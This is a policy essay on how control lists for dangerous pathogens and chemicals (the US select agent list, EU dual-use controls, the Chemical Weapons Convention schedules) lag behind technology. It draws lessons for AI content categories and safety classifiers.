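# Why lists of dangerous pathogens and chemicals fall behind technology, and what this means for AI content categories

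## What is a control list, and what is an AI content category?

A control list is a legal list of named agents, chemicals or goods whose possession, transfer, export or use a government restricts. The United States has one for dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, has three, known as schedules. An AI content category is similar. It is an AI company's description of a kind of request its models should refuse, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. Both require someone to write down in advance what is dangerous, and the technology keeps changing afterward.

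### The parts of a control list

One example of a control list is the European Union's list of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civil and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the EU regulation, describes an annex that runs from nuclear materials to lasers, computers and marine equipment. Each entry in such a list has a scope, which is the set of things its words cover, and a legal effect, which is what the law requires for anything within that scope. Under the EU list, an exporter must get authorisation before the item leaves the Union, tell the authorities who will use it and for what, and keep records for five years. Other lists have different effects. A US laboratory, for instance, must register with the federal government before it may hold a select agent.

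A list also needs a body that may amend it and a procedure for doing so. The European Commission can amend the EU list without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have two months to object, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

Most of the entries, however, come from four informal groups of governments rather than from the Commission. There is one group each for conventional arms, nuclear goods, missile technology, and chemical and biological items, according to *Dual-Use Items* by Austria's economy ministry, BMWET. The conventional arms group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus, so a single member can block a change even when experts agree on it. Russia has blocked changes since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells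 in *EU updates dual-use control list*. Several EU countries responded with national lists of their own, and in 2025 the Commission added blocked items to the EU list anyway.

### Four ways to write an entry

Suppose a restaurant owner decides to put a sign on the door so that guests can eat undisturbed. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) used the sign "No dogs allowed" to show how rules can fail to serve their purpose. A sign on the same door can also illustrate the four ways of writing an entry.

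A restaurant owner who wants to keep dogs out could ban poodles and terriers by name. The waiter then only has to recognise two breeds, but the ban doesn't cover spaniels. Many pathogen lists work like this, naming organisms such as *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium. *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "taxonomic list" for any list that identifies what it controls by species or by a wider biological group.

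A "no dogs" rule is a class-wide listing. It covers every breed, including any developed later. The equivalent in a chemical or drug law is an entry for a defined family of substances, so the regulator doesn't have to name each one.

A third sign might read "No animals that bite or foul the floor." This is a function-based rule. It depends on what the animal does, so it excludes a bad-tempered goose but allows a placid dog. An outcome-based rule is similar, but it applies to what an activity could lead to. "No behaviour that could injure a guest" would also cover a child who teases the placid dog. Rules like these leave the waiter with more to decide. In Schauer's example, a police officer told to ticket everyone who drives faster than 55 miles per hour measures speed, but one told to "ensure safe driving" has to work out what safe driving is.

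The last part of the sign is a catch-all clause: "Nothing, whether or not this sign mentions it, that you bring in order to disturb other guests." This now covers the parrot and the trumpet, provided the waiter can tell why the guest brought them. The EU regulation has such a clause for unlisted goods. BMWET gives two conditions for applying it: a critical end-use, such as a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and knowledge of that end-use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no list and forbids biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The weakness of such rules is that purpose is hard to prove. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) noted that under the US law that carries out the treaty, a prosecutor would have to show that the holder lacked peaceful intentions.

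| Kind of entry | The sign on the door | What the waiter has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Named item | No poodles, no terriers | The breed |
| Class-wide listing | No dogs | Whether the animal is a dog |
| Function or outcome | No animals that bite; no behaviour that could injure a guest | What the animal does, or what could happen |
| Catch-all clause | Nothing that you bring in order to disturb guests | The guest's purpose |

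The approaches in the lower rows should need rewriting less often, at least in principle, but they are harder to apply. Regulators often combine approaches, as the EU regulation does by supplementing its long annex with the catch-all clause.

### Under-inclusion, over-inclusion and dual-use

A "No dogs allowed" rule lets in a bear and a pig but turns away a guide dog. Missing something dangerous is called under-inclusion, and catching something harmless is called over-inclusion. Schauer explains both by the gap between a rule and its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is a proxy for "only responsible people should drive", but it excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits many reckless adults. New technology regularly creates situations that a rule's drafters could not have imagined, and Schauer notes that even a rule that fit its purpose perfectly when it was written can fit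 badly in such situations.

Officials can more easily make an exception for something a rule wrongly covers than extend the rule to something it wrongly omits. A waiter who lets in a guide dog despite a no-dogs rule seems to assume less power than one who extends the rule to pigs, though Schauer notes that this depends on a view about which mistakes of official power are worse. Pathogen lists show a similar imbalance. US officials can exclude a weakened strain of a select agent from control case by case, whereas controlling a dangerous organism that the list's wording doesn't cover generally requires an amendment.

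Over-inclusion still does damage in the meantime. Millett and colleagues cite export controls on "SARS-related coronaviruses", a phrase that can be read to include SARS-CoV-2, which causes Covid-19. Outside the United States, this wording may have restricted researchers' access to the virus when it was already spreading everywhere and they urgently needed it to develop countermeasures.

The damage arises because dangerous things also have legitimate uses. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies the term "dual-use" to knowledge, methods, products and technologies from peaceful research that someone could use to cause harm. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) traces the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. That report also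 marked a shift in concern to research itself, which *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes. Earlier policy had tried to stop the spread of materials and technologies, for instance through export controls.

Regulators can't simply separate medical knowledge from harmful knowledge, because much of it is the same. To contain an outbreak and treat the sick, doctors need to know how an agent spreads, how it causes disease and what is in its genome. *Benefits of a European Project on Diagnostics of Highly Pathogenic Agents* calls such results indispensable for prevention and treatment, but acknowledges that someone could misuse them. A finding doesn't show how a reader intends to use it, and misuse is hard to foresee. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* says that predicting it would take extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of the people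 responsible.

### Revision lag and its three parts

Revision lag is the time from public knowledge of a risk to the day a changed rule takes effect. It is the sum of three intervals:

- **Recognising the risk**: from the first public evidence, such as a published paper, a police seizure or an attack, to the day a responsible body formally takes the matter up.
- **Deciding**: from that day to the adoption of a changed rule.
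- **Taking effect**: from adoption to the day the rule binds people.

The sum of the intervals matters because a quick decision can come after a decade of inattention or before a long wait. The starting date is the hardest to establish because evidence often accumulates gradually. If there is no record of when officials took up a matter, only the combined length of the first two intervals can be known.

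Some delay in recognition is deliberate. Officials may add a new pathogen to the US select agent list only after scientists have named it and studied how it works, how much of a threat it poses and what counters it. The National Research Council therefore called the select agent rules "necessarily backward-looking". It also saw a benefit in the delay, because officials have time to consider how a listing would affect legitimate research. In 2022 WHO found that oversight in general trails the life sciences, and attributed this to the rapid spread of biotechnology, the absence of governance structures in many countries and the merging of biology with fields such as AI. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) still described the pace of science as a key challenge for regulators.

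The EU list shows the other two intervals in more detail. Its 2025 update reflected decisions that the international groups had taken in 2024. The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025, at least eight months after those decisions. It was published on 14 November and took effect the next day. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the dates for all six updates between late 2021 and late 2025, and the gap between adoption and publication ranges from 63 to 91 days. The latest update followed the same pattern. The Commission announced it on 14 September 2026 and it took effect on 20 November, according to the trade software company AEB in *Check your material master*.

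One change in the Commission's report went much faster than the others. In May 2022 the Commission removed Russia from the destinations eligible for simplified export permits, and the change was published the day after it was adopted. This measure changed a list of countries rather than a technical annex, so it is not a fair benchmark for the others, but it does show that the time between adoption and publication can be very short when governments want it to be.

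### Content categories and classifiers

A content category is a written description of a kind of request or output that an AI system should refuse, limit or flag. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise language models, uses only eleven categories, including hate speech, privacy, self-harm and "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). The CBRN label does not name specific organisms or chemicals, although the policy text behind a developer's own category may well name some.

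The written policy takes effect only when a developer builds it into a system, and there are two main ways to do that. One is to train the model itself to decline requests. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. On dual-use subjects such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, the model gives the general public high-level explanations but withholds actionable steps. It should fully answer a student who asks how vaccines prepare the immune system and refuse anyone who asks for help with a weapon. Working scientists' questions fall between these cases and account for much of the difficulty.

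The other way is a classifier, a model that checks whether a request or an output falls in a content category. *BELLS-O* distinguishes input moderation, which checks what the user asks, from output moderation, which checks what the model answers, and uses the same categories for both. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a typical recent classifier, which labels content safe or unsafe and can also name the categories violated and write brief reasoning before its verdict. At OpenAI, a flagged answer does not reach the user. The flag also starts an automated review, with human reviewers where necessary, and the company may suspend the account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the same layers and adds a rapid-response capability for fixing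 weaknesses as they are found.

The vocabulary of control lists applies fairly well to AI content categories. The category corresponds to the list entry, its description sets the scope, and the effect is a refusal, a block or an account suspension, though a company usually writes the text, not a legislature. A category can also be under-inclusive or over-inclusive in practice, either because its wording fits the danger badly or because the classifier fits the wording badly. Even a well-drafted category may therefore let dangerous content through or stop a harmless question.

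Revision lag needs a similar adjustment, because a policy change has no effect until the model or classifier acts on it. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that classifiers built around a fixed set of categories need retraining or relabelling before they can handle a new category. Some newer classifiers, including *Nemotron 3.5*, can instead take a custom policy written in ordinary prose as input, along with the content they check.

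### Physical things and information

A company can rewrite its policy without a treaty conference, so content categories ought to have a shorter revision lag than control lists. The comparison to test is whether they do, and whether they also miss more dangers or block more legitimate work than control lists.

The comparison between control lists and content categories is limited because control lists mostly govern physical things, while content categories govern information. Governments first drew up taxonomic lists to control physical access to organisms, and Millett and colleagues, who criticize the lists, still consider them an excellent tool for that job. A vial is kept in one place and has an owner who can register it, whereas the same explanation can appear in a thousand textbooks, and a model must either repeat or withhold it, usually without being able to identify the person asking.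 However, the EU's dual-use list also covers software and technology, and a researcher who sends a controlled file abroad counts as an exporter.

The two kinds of control also apply at different stages on the way to harm. OpenAI notes that the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier to misusing information from a model, though not an absolute one. A person who gets past a content category may still need a material that only a control list keeps out of reach. If that material is missing from the list, updating the category faster would not make up for the gap.

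## How quickly have lists of dangerous pathogens been revised?

US law requires officials to review the select agent list every two years. Regulators took about six years to add an anthrax-like bacterium to the list and more than nine to add the SARS virus. They removed three livestock bacteria almost ten years after first asking the public about it. In 2021, however, they published one new entry that took effect the same day.

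### How the US list changes

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the list in 1996 with 46 agents and toxins. By 2008 it had grown to 79, according to Wells, Grisham and Parker in *Trimming tiers* (2025). A 2010 presidential order called for a shorter list, and in 2012 regulators cut it to 66. They also placed the agents they considered most open to deliberate misuse in a stricter category called Tier 1. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must assess its staff before giving them access and monitor them afterwards.

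Two agencies run the programme. CDC, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covers threats to people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers threats to animals and plants. Some agents threaten both people and livestock, so both agencies regulate them. If CDC removes one of these agents from its list, APHIS may keep it on the APHIS list.

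A 2002 bioterrorism law requires HHS, before it lists an agent, to consider the effect of exposure on human health, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people, whether drugs and vaccines work against it, and anything else the health secretary considers appropriate (CDC, Federal Register, 2024). In 2018, Congress added another test for agricultural agents, which APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) quotes. The agriculture secretary must now also consider whether a listing would seriously harm research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list.

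A committee of scientists from across the federal government advises on changes. The agencies usually begin by publishing an advance notice and asking the public what to add or remove. They then publish a proposed rule with specific changes and take comments again, generally for 60 days. They answer those comments in the final rule, which typically takes effect 30 or 60 days later.

The law requires the agencies to review and republish the list at least every two years, but they have fallen well behind. APHIS wrote in 2024 that it had started its latest review within two years of completing the previous one, so it apparently counts the two years from the end of one review to the start of the next. The previous review ended in January 2017 and the latest in December 2024, almost eight years later. Earlier reviews were a little more frequent, but APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection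 Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2012) presented the results of only the third, ten years after the law passed.

If APHIS keeps counting in this way, the next review has to begin by about the end of 2026. In September 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on a new form for reporting unregistered agents that a laboratory discovers, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). The proposal would not change which agents are on the list.

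A review can also leave the list unchanged. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2017) concluded a review of almost two years and adopted none of the several removals the agency had proposed.

### An anthrax-like bacterium

In 2010 scientists identified a strain of *Bacillus cereus* that causes a disease resembling anthrax. Most strains of this species are of no concern to regulators. The US list already included the anthrax bacterium, *Bacillus anthracis*, but that entry did not cover the new strain, which belonged to a different species. The United States listed the strain only in 2016, and Millett and colleagues use the case to illustrate how slow updates can be.

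The delay may have been longer than six years. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2016) dates the first isolation of the bacterium, from gorillas and chimpanzees in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, to about a decade before the listing. But scientists then needed time to work out what it was, so 2010 is the fairer starting point.

The advisory committee took up the question in December 2015. CDC published the rule nine months later, on 14 September 2016, and it took effect on 14 October. CDC issued it as an interim final rule and invited comments only afterwards, which US law allows when an agency finds "good cause" to skip the usual consultation. CDC argued that any delay would be contrary to the public interest because it considered the strain as serious a threat as anthrax. It put the strain in Tier 1, although a second advisory panel had recommended listing it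 outside that tier.

The rule affected hardly anyone, because CDC knew of only one US institution that held the strain, and that institution was already registered for Tier 1 agents. CDC had received two comments, both in favour, when it confirmed the rule in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2017). It had mistakenly left the name off a second list in the same regulations, of agents that laboratories must report immediately, and corrected this in January 2017.

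The delay therefore probably did little damage in the United States. It is still a worrying precedent, because more than five of the six years passed before the committee considered the strain.

### The SARS virus

The SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003 reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774, but HHS (2009) did not propose listing the virus until 13 July 2009. Its reasons had mostly been apparent for years: the virus could kill, especially the elderly, it spread easily from person to person, and there was no approved vaccine or antiviral drug.

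The proposal would have required dozens of laboratories to register and adopt security measures, as CIDRAP News reported in *CDC proposes to list SARS virus as select agent* (2009). All ten commenters, from universities, companies, public health laboratories and government facilities, opposed the listing. They mainly argued that the cost and burden of registration would keep expert researchers from important work and so make the public less safe.

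CDC decided on the proposal as part of its next full review, which began with an advance notice in July 2010. This time three commenters supported the listing, pointing out that the virus had infected laboratory workers and no longer circulated in nature. CDC agreed with them in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), and added that most people probably had little immunity to the virus because it had disappeared. The agency published the rule on 5 October 2012, and it took effect on 4 December. Unregistered laboratories had until April 2013 to comply in full.

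By then CDC's records listed 119 institutions as holding the virus, and 42 of them were not registered in the select agent programme. CDC thought that 38 of the 42 might actually have the virus or its genetic material, and 22 of those were companies. Unlike in the *Bacillus cereus* case, the lag had a practical consequence, because for nine years after the epidemic dozens of institutions could keep the virus without registering.

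The same rule added Chapare and Lujo, two newly described viruses that cause haemorrhagic fever. CDC had proposed Chapare in August 2009 and Lujo in October 2011, but both listings took effect on the same day as the SARS listing. The process took about 14 months for Lujo and more than three years for Chapare and SARS, so the timing depended largely on when the review finished. A pathogen that just misses one review may not be listed until the next, unless CDC treats it as urgent.

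One commenter suggested adding the whole group of related haemorrhagic fever viruses. CDC refused because the viruses differ in how severe a disease they cause and how easily they spread, and said it would continue to judge them one by one. This avoids listing viruses that don't belong there, but regulators must make a new decision for each new virus.

In *Cranking Up Biosecurity*, published in *The Scientist* in 2012, Akst warned that the listing could hamper research. The ten opponents in 2009 had expected the same.

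### Ten years to remove Brucella

Removing an agent can take as long as adding one. *Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, a disease of cattle, bison and other animals that people can also catch. In February 2015 CDC (2015) asked whether it should take three species, *B. abortus*, *B. melitensis* and *B. suis*, off the list. It proposed removing them in January 2016.

A year later, CDC kept them on the list. It wrote only that it had considered expert advice and public comments and might return to the question. The rest of the rule dealt largely with laboratory safety, including new requirements for confirming that inactivated samples are dead. CDC had proposed these requirements after the Defense Department accidentally sent out potentially live anthrax samples in 2015. The incident may have made officials reluctant to loosen the list at the same time, though CDC did not say so.

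The agencies started again on 17 March 2020. APHIS's notice in the Federal Register, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2020), drew 221 comments. CDC received 335, of which 325 supported removing at least one of the species and two wanted to keep them. The advisory committee reviewed the comments in seven meetings between June and December 2020. The next step in CDC's account is the proposed rule of 30 January 2024, more than three years later. The pandemic must have taken up much of the agency's time, but there was little opposition to removal.

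Both agencies published final rules on 17 December 2024, which took effect on 16 January 2025. CDC separated the changes to the list from a larger set of proposed changes to laboratory requirements, partly to avoid delaying the list further. In its summary, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, the Federal Select Agent Program said more rules on biosafety and security would follow.

### The burden on research

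The pressure to remove *Brucella* came mostly from people who work with it. Researchers and animal health groups told CDC that the rules hindered work on diagnostic tests and wildlife vaccines, and that fewer people were entering the field. State veterinarians and livestock associations added that existing tests often gave false positives, which threatened farm businesses, and that delisting would bring better tests sooner. APHIS accepted the argument about research, saying when it announced the final rule that the select agent rules keep the public safe but also limit research into countermeasures and treatments.

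These comments are testimony from interested parties, not measurements. The medical case for removal didn't depend on them, because brucellosis rarely kills people or spreads between them, and antibiotics work against it. When it proposed the change, APHIS (2024) also argued that modern livestock production made the agents unlikely to spread. One opponent wanted to wait for a better vaccine, claiming that more than 300 veterinary workers had been exposed in an incident abroad while vaccinating cattle. APHIS replied that antibiotics were widely available in the United States and that deaths were rare.

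The bacteria are still regulated after delisting. Farmers and vets must report outbreaks, the national eradication programme continues under another law, and the recommended laboratory safety level is unchanged.

Wells and colleagues point out that regulators have published criteria for adding agents but none for removing them, so a researcher can't tell what evidence would be enough to remove one. They call the system a "regulatory one-way street" and note that no mechanism exists for testing whether the rules reduce risk. The phrase is a fair description of Tier 1, which has gained two members since 2012 and lost none, but it exaggerates for the system as a whole, since CDC removed or excluded 13 agents and toxins in 2012 and added three.

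The second of those was Nipah virus, which the 2024 rule moved to Tier 1. Nine of the ten people who commented on the move opposed it, most because CDC had not shown why Nipah deserved the designation more than other highly dangerous agents already on the list. CDC went ahead, citing the virus's ability to spread between people and a fatality rate of at least 40%. APHIS also regulates Nipah but had forgotten to propose the same change, so it added the change to its final rule to keep the two agencies' regulations consistent.

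The other two removals in 2024 were African horse sickness virus and a fungus-like plant pathogen, *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*. One commenter objected to delisting the horse virus because no vaccine was available in the United States. APHIS answered that the virus spreads only through insects and that vaccines exist abroad.

CDC dropped another proposal, which would have taken the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1 but left the toxin there. Laboratories explained that they would have to apply two sets of rules to different steps of the same experiment. CDC agreed that this would be confusing and left both in Tier 1, although it no longer thought that the bacteria met the standard.

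CDC proposed replacing "monkeypox virus" on the select agent list with the name of the more dangerous of its two variants, since it had excluded the milder one in 2012. But standard tests often couldn't tell the variants apart, and during the 2022 outbreak the programme had issued guidance that a sample of unknown variant counted as a select agent. CDC kept the old name so that this would remain clear. For other viruses whose names have changed, a footnote now refers laboratories to the programme's website for the current names.

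One commenter argued that the programme should stop using lists altogether, a view many synthetic biologists partly share. CDC replied that the law requires it to maintain a list.

### A listing that took effect the same day

The fastest change came during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 17 November 2021, CDC listed laboratory-made hybrids of the original SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) took effect the day it was published. Laboratories had until 17 December to declare any such viruses and until 15 February 2022 to register them. They also needed CDC's approval before making new ones.

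CDC used the same "good cause" exception as for *Bacillus cereus*. It argued that consulting first was impracticable because nobody was overseeing these experiments and CDC could not predict how infectious or harmful the results would be. CDC followed the normal procedure afterwards and issued the final rule in March 2023.

It is less certain how long the whole process took, because there is no clear date on which the risk became public, but the pandemic virus itself had been known for less than two years. The listing was also easy in that, by May 2022, no institution had asked to register such a virus and only three comments had arrived, according to CDC (2022). SARS-CoV-2 itself has never been on the select agent list, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, so the rule did not affect the thousands of laboratories working with it.

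| Change to the US list | First public evidence | Officials take it up | Rule published | Rule in effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax-like *Bacillus cereus* added | 2010 | December 2015 | 14 September 2016 | 14 October 2016 | About 6 years |
| SARS virus added | 2003 | July 2009 | 5 October 2012 | 4 December 2012 | More than 9 years |
| SARS hybrids added | No clear date | No public date | 17 November 2021 | 17 November 2021 | Less than 2 years from the start of the pandemic |
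| Three *Brucella* species removed | No clear date | February 2015 | 17 December 2024 | 16 January 2025 | Almost 10 years from the first notice |
| Nipah virus moved to Tier 1 | No clear date | January 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 16 January 2025 | Almost 1 year from the proposal |

Five conspicuous cases can't establish an average delay, and the third column shows only when officials acted in public. They may have discussed SARS well before 2009. No rule took more than 60 days to come into force, so that last step was never the main source of delay. For *Bacillus cereus* and SARS, most of the delay came before any formal step, so starting earlier would have helped more than speeding up the procedure. For *Brucella*, by contrast, officials raised the question in 2015 and then needed two full reviews to answer it.

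The two interim rules also suggest that CDC can move quickly when few laboratories stand to lose anything. One rule affected a single registered institution, and the other affected none, as far as CDC knew six months later. Listing the SARS virus affected more than a hundred institutions, and a three-year delay followed their objections. This doesn't establish that the objections caused the delay, but a virus that many laboratories already hold is harder to list, and it is more important to get the decision right.

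### The Australia Group and the pandemic virus

Export controls had a different problem in 2020, when it became unclear what the lists covered even though their wording had not changed.

The Australia Group is the one that covers chemical and biological items among the four informal groups behind the EU's dual-use list. Its members agree on common lists, including one of human and animal pathogens and toxins, and each government applies the controls through its own law. According to *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls* (Millett and Rutten, 2020), the group's pathogen list included "severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus" in 2020, as did the US and British lists.

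Export control lists included "severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus" because of the 2003 epidemic. That phrase is also the formal name of a species, and in March 2020 the international committee that names viruses placed SARS-CoV-2 in it. Read literally, the lists now required a licence to export the pandemic virus, although no export official had decided that they should.

An exporter could also read the entry as deliberately broad, to cover relatives of the 2003 virus, or as limited to viruses that cause a disease like SARS. The second reading would exclude SARS-CoV-2, since Covid-19 is clinically different. The exporter could not tell which reading a licensing officer would adopt.

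The uncertainty extended beyond samples of the virus, because the controls also covered genes specific to a listed virus, and some genes of the two viruses are more than 90% identical. Diagnostic kits routinely contain short pieces of viral DNA to confirm that the test works. Millett and Rutten thought it conceivable that such kits would need export licences in the middle of a pandemic. Even finding out whether an item needs a licence can take months.

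Governments dealt with this in different ways:

- **United States**: the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on dual-use goods, published guidance that SARS-CoV-2 was not subject to them.
- **United Kingdom**: officials updated their control lists and notices to exporters several times in the first half of 2020 without mentioning the virus. When Millett and Rutten contacted the Department for International Trade, it confirmed in writing on 15 April that the virus was not on the UK lists. Exporters needed no licence for samples or genetic elements unless they knew or suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction.
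- **Australia Group**: members met in February 2020 and added precursors of the Novichok nerve agents to the chemical list, but issued no clarification about the virus.

The British reply settled the legal question only for those who received it or knew to ask. Public guidance like that of the United States is more useful, and it didn't require amending the list. Millett and Rutten found no comparable public statement from other governments. Three years later, Millett and colleagues reported that the Australia Group's common lists still lacked a clarification.

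It is hard to say how much harm this did. Millett and Rutten show that the rules were ambiguous, but they do not document any delayed shipments, and they leave open whether researchers were applying for licences at all. Many exporters may have sent their samples without licences, which would have avoided delays to research but is a poor way for a weapons control to work.

Part of the problem is easy to fix. A US government database assigns separate numbers to the species as a whole and to the 2003 virus, and Millett and colleagues suggest that lists cite these numbers alongside the names. Governments that wanted to control only the older virus could then specify it by its number.

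Millett and Rutten also considered listing diseases instead of pathogens. An entry for SARS would not have covered the virus that causes Covid-19, and an entry for anthrax would have covered the anthrax-like *Bacillus cereus* without a six-year wait. But officials would have to define each disease by its symptoms, and they might not know which disease a new pathogen causes until it had infected a person or an animal.

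## Why did the chemical weapons schedules go unchanged for 22 years?

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 with three schedules of chemicals. Its members first agreed to change them in November 2019, more than 22 years later, and the new entries took effect in June 2020. By then someone had used one of the missing chemicals, a Novichok nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury. For most of those 22 years, no government proposed a change. The treaty already banned the use of Novichok agents, and the governments that knew about them did not want to publicise them. The amendment procedure can finish in about a year, so it explains only a small part of the delay.

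### What the treaty bans and what it inspects

The treaty bans chemical weapons through a catch-all clause, the general purpose criterion, which treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medical research, and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) calls the criterion a pillar of the treaty's resilience, because it applies to purposes rather than particular technologies. The criterion covered Novichok agents from the start, although Schedule 1 did not list them.

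The schedules serve the narrower purpose of determining which chemicals governments must routinely declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as precursors for them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that also have peaceful uses in smaller quantities, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses widely.

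Schedule 1 chemicals carry the heaviest duties. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a government must give the location and a detailed technical description of a Schedule 1 facility, report every year on its past and planned activities, and notify the OPCW of transfers of these chemicals to other countries. Inspectors visit a newly declared facility as soon as possible.

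The restaurant from the earlier example would work the same way if its sign banned anything brought in to disturb other guests, but the waiter searched bags only for trumpets and parrots. A guest with a drum would be breaking the rule, but the search would miss it, and the waiter would probably not find out until the guest started playing.

A government that made an unlisted nerve agent as a weapon likewise broke the treaty, and it had to declare its weapons programme even if the agent was not on the schedules. Kelle reports in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that in March 2018 Britain accused Russia of having failed for years to declare programmes dating from the 1970s, and that Russia rejected the accusation. But a laboratory that worked with an unlisted agent had nothing to report under the schedules. Without routine inspections, other members must already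 suspect a violation before they look for one. They can then ask for clarification or demand a challenge inspection, but either step means confronting another government.

### How members change a schedule

An ordinary amendment to the treaty fails if a single member votes against it, and governments must ratify it afterwards. Changes to the schedules have an easier route, which appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments*:

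1. Any member state may propose a change. It sends the text to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes it on to all members.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate what the change would mean for the treaty and its implementation.
3. The Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, has 90 days from receipt of the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. Members have another 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
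5. If any member objects, the next Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, makes the decision.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

If everyone takes the full time allowed and nobody objects, this adds up to 360 days. Unlike in the Wassenaar Arrangement, one member's objection can't defeat a proposal, but it may delay the proposal for many months, until the next Conference. The OPCW's officials and scientific advisers can't start the procedure themselves and can only suggest that a government do so.

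### Why nobody proposed a change before 2018

Soviet scientists developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to include them when they negotiated the treaty. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, the governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and methods, and worried that publicising a new class of nerve agents would help it spread. Schedule 1 therefore omitted the class when the treaty opened for signature in 1993.

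Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme and later exposed it, described the Novichok agents in a book that Costanzi and Koblentz date to 2009. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the agents in 2011 but could not confirm the published accounts, which contradicted one another. Kelle writes that even in 2018 no available document gave verifiable data on the agents' toxicity, on treatment for victims or on ways to detect them.

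Each of these problems made the other harder to solve. Governments with better information kept it to themselves, and the advisers could hardly base a recommendation on a whistleblower's book and conflicting papers. The burden on research, which dominated the argument over the SARS virus, can't have mattered much here, because the advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichok agents. The general purpose criterion may also have made a listing seem less urgent, since using the agents as weapons was already illegal.

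### From Salisbury to the new entries

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, was poisoned in Salisbury along with his daughter. On 30 June two people in nearby Amesbury were exposed to the same chemical from a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement. An OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed the chemical that Britain had identified.

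Members raised the possibility of amending the schedules within weeks of the attack. Guatemala asked about it on 4 April 2018, and two weeks later Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft an amendment. Kelle observes that those calling for a draft had not fully appreciated that a member state had to formally propose the change. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack.

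Their joint proposal was to list two whole families of Novichok agents. Kelle estimates that this would cover about 300 billion theoretically possible chemicals, not counting some further variations. Russia complained that the listing included chemicals that might not be very toxic, and also that two families might not be enough. Its own proposal of 30 November defined the same two families much more narrowly and added three other groups. One of these was carbamates, an unrelated class that the United States had studied as potential weapons during the Cold War but never weaponized.

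The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not block it. On 25 February the Council voted to reject the Russian package, largely because OPCW staff had found that one of its five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package, which sent both proposals to the Conference in November.

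Russia suggested merging the two texts, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the disputed group, and on 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Director-General Fernando Arias notified members on 10 December, so the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020. Arias said the change showed the treaty's adaptability (Kimball, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*).

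That is a generous description unless one starts counting in 2018:

| Starting point | Date | Time until 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty opens for signature without the class | 1993 | About 27 years |
| Mirzayanov's book | 2009 | About 11 years |
| Scientific advisers consider the class | 2011 | About 9 years |
| Salisbury attack | 4 March 2018 | 2 years and 3 months |
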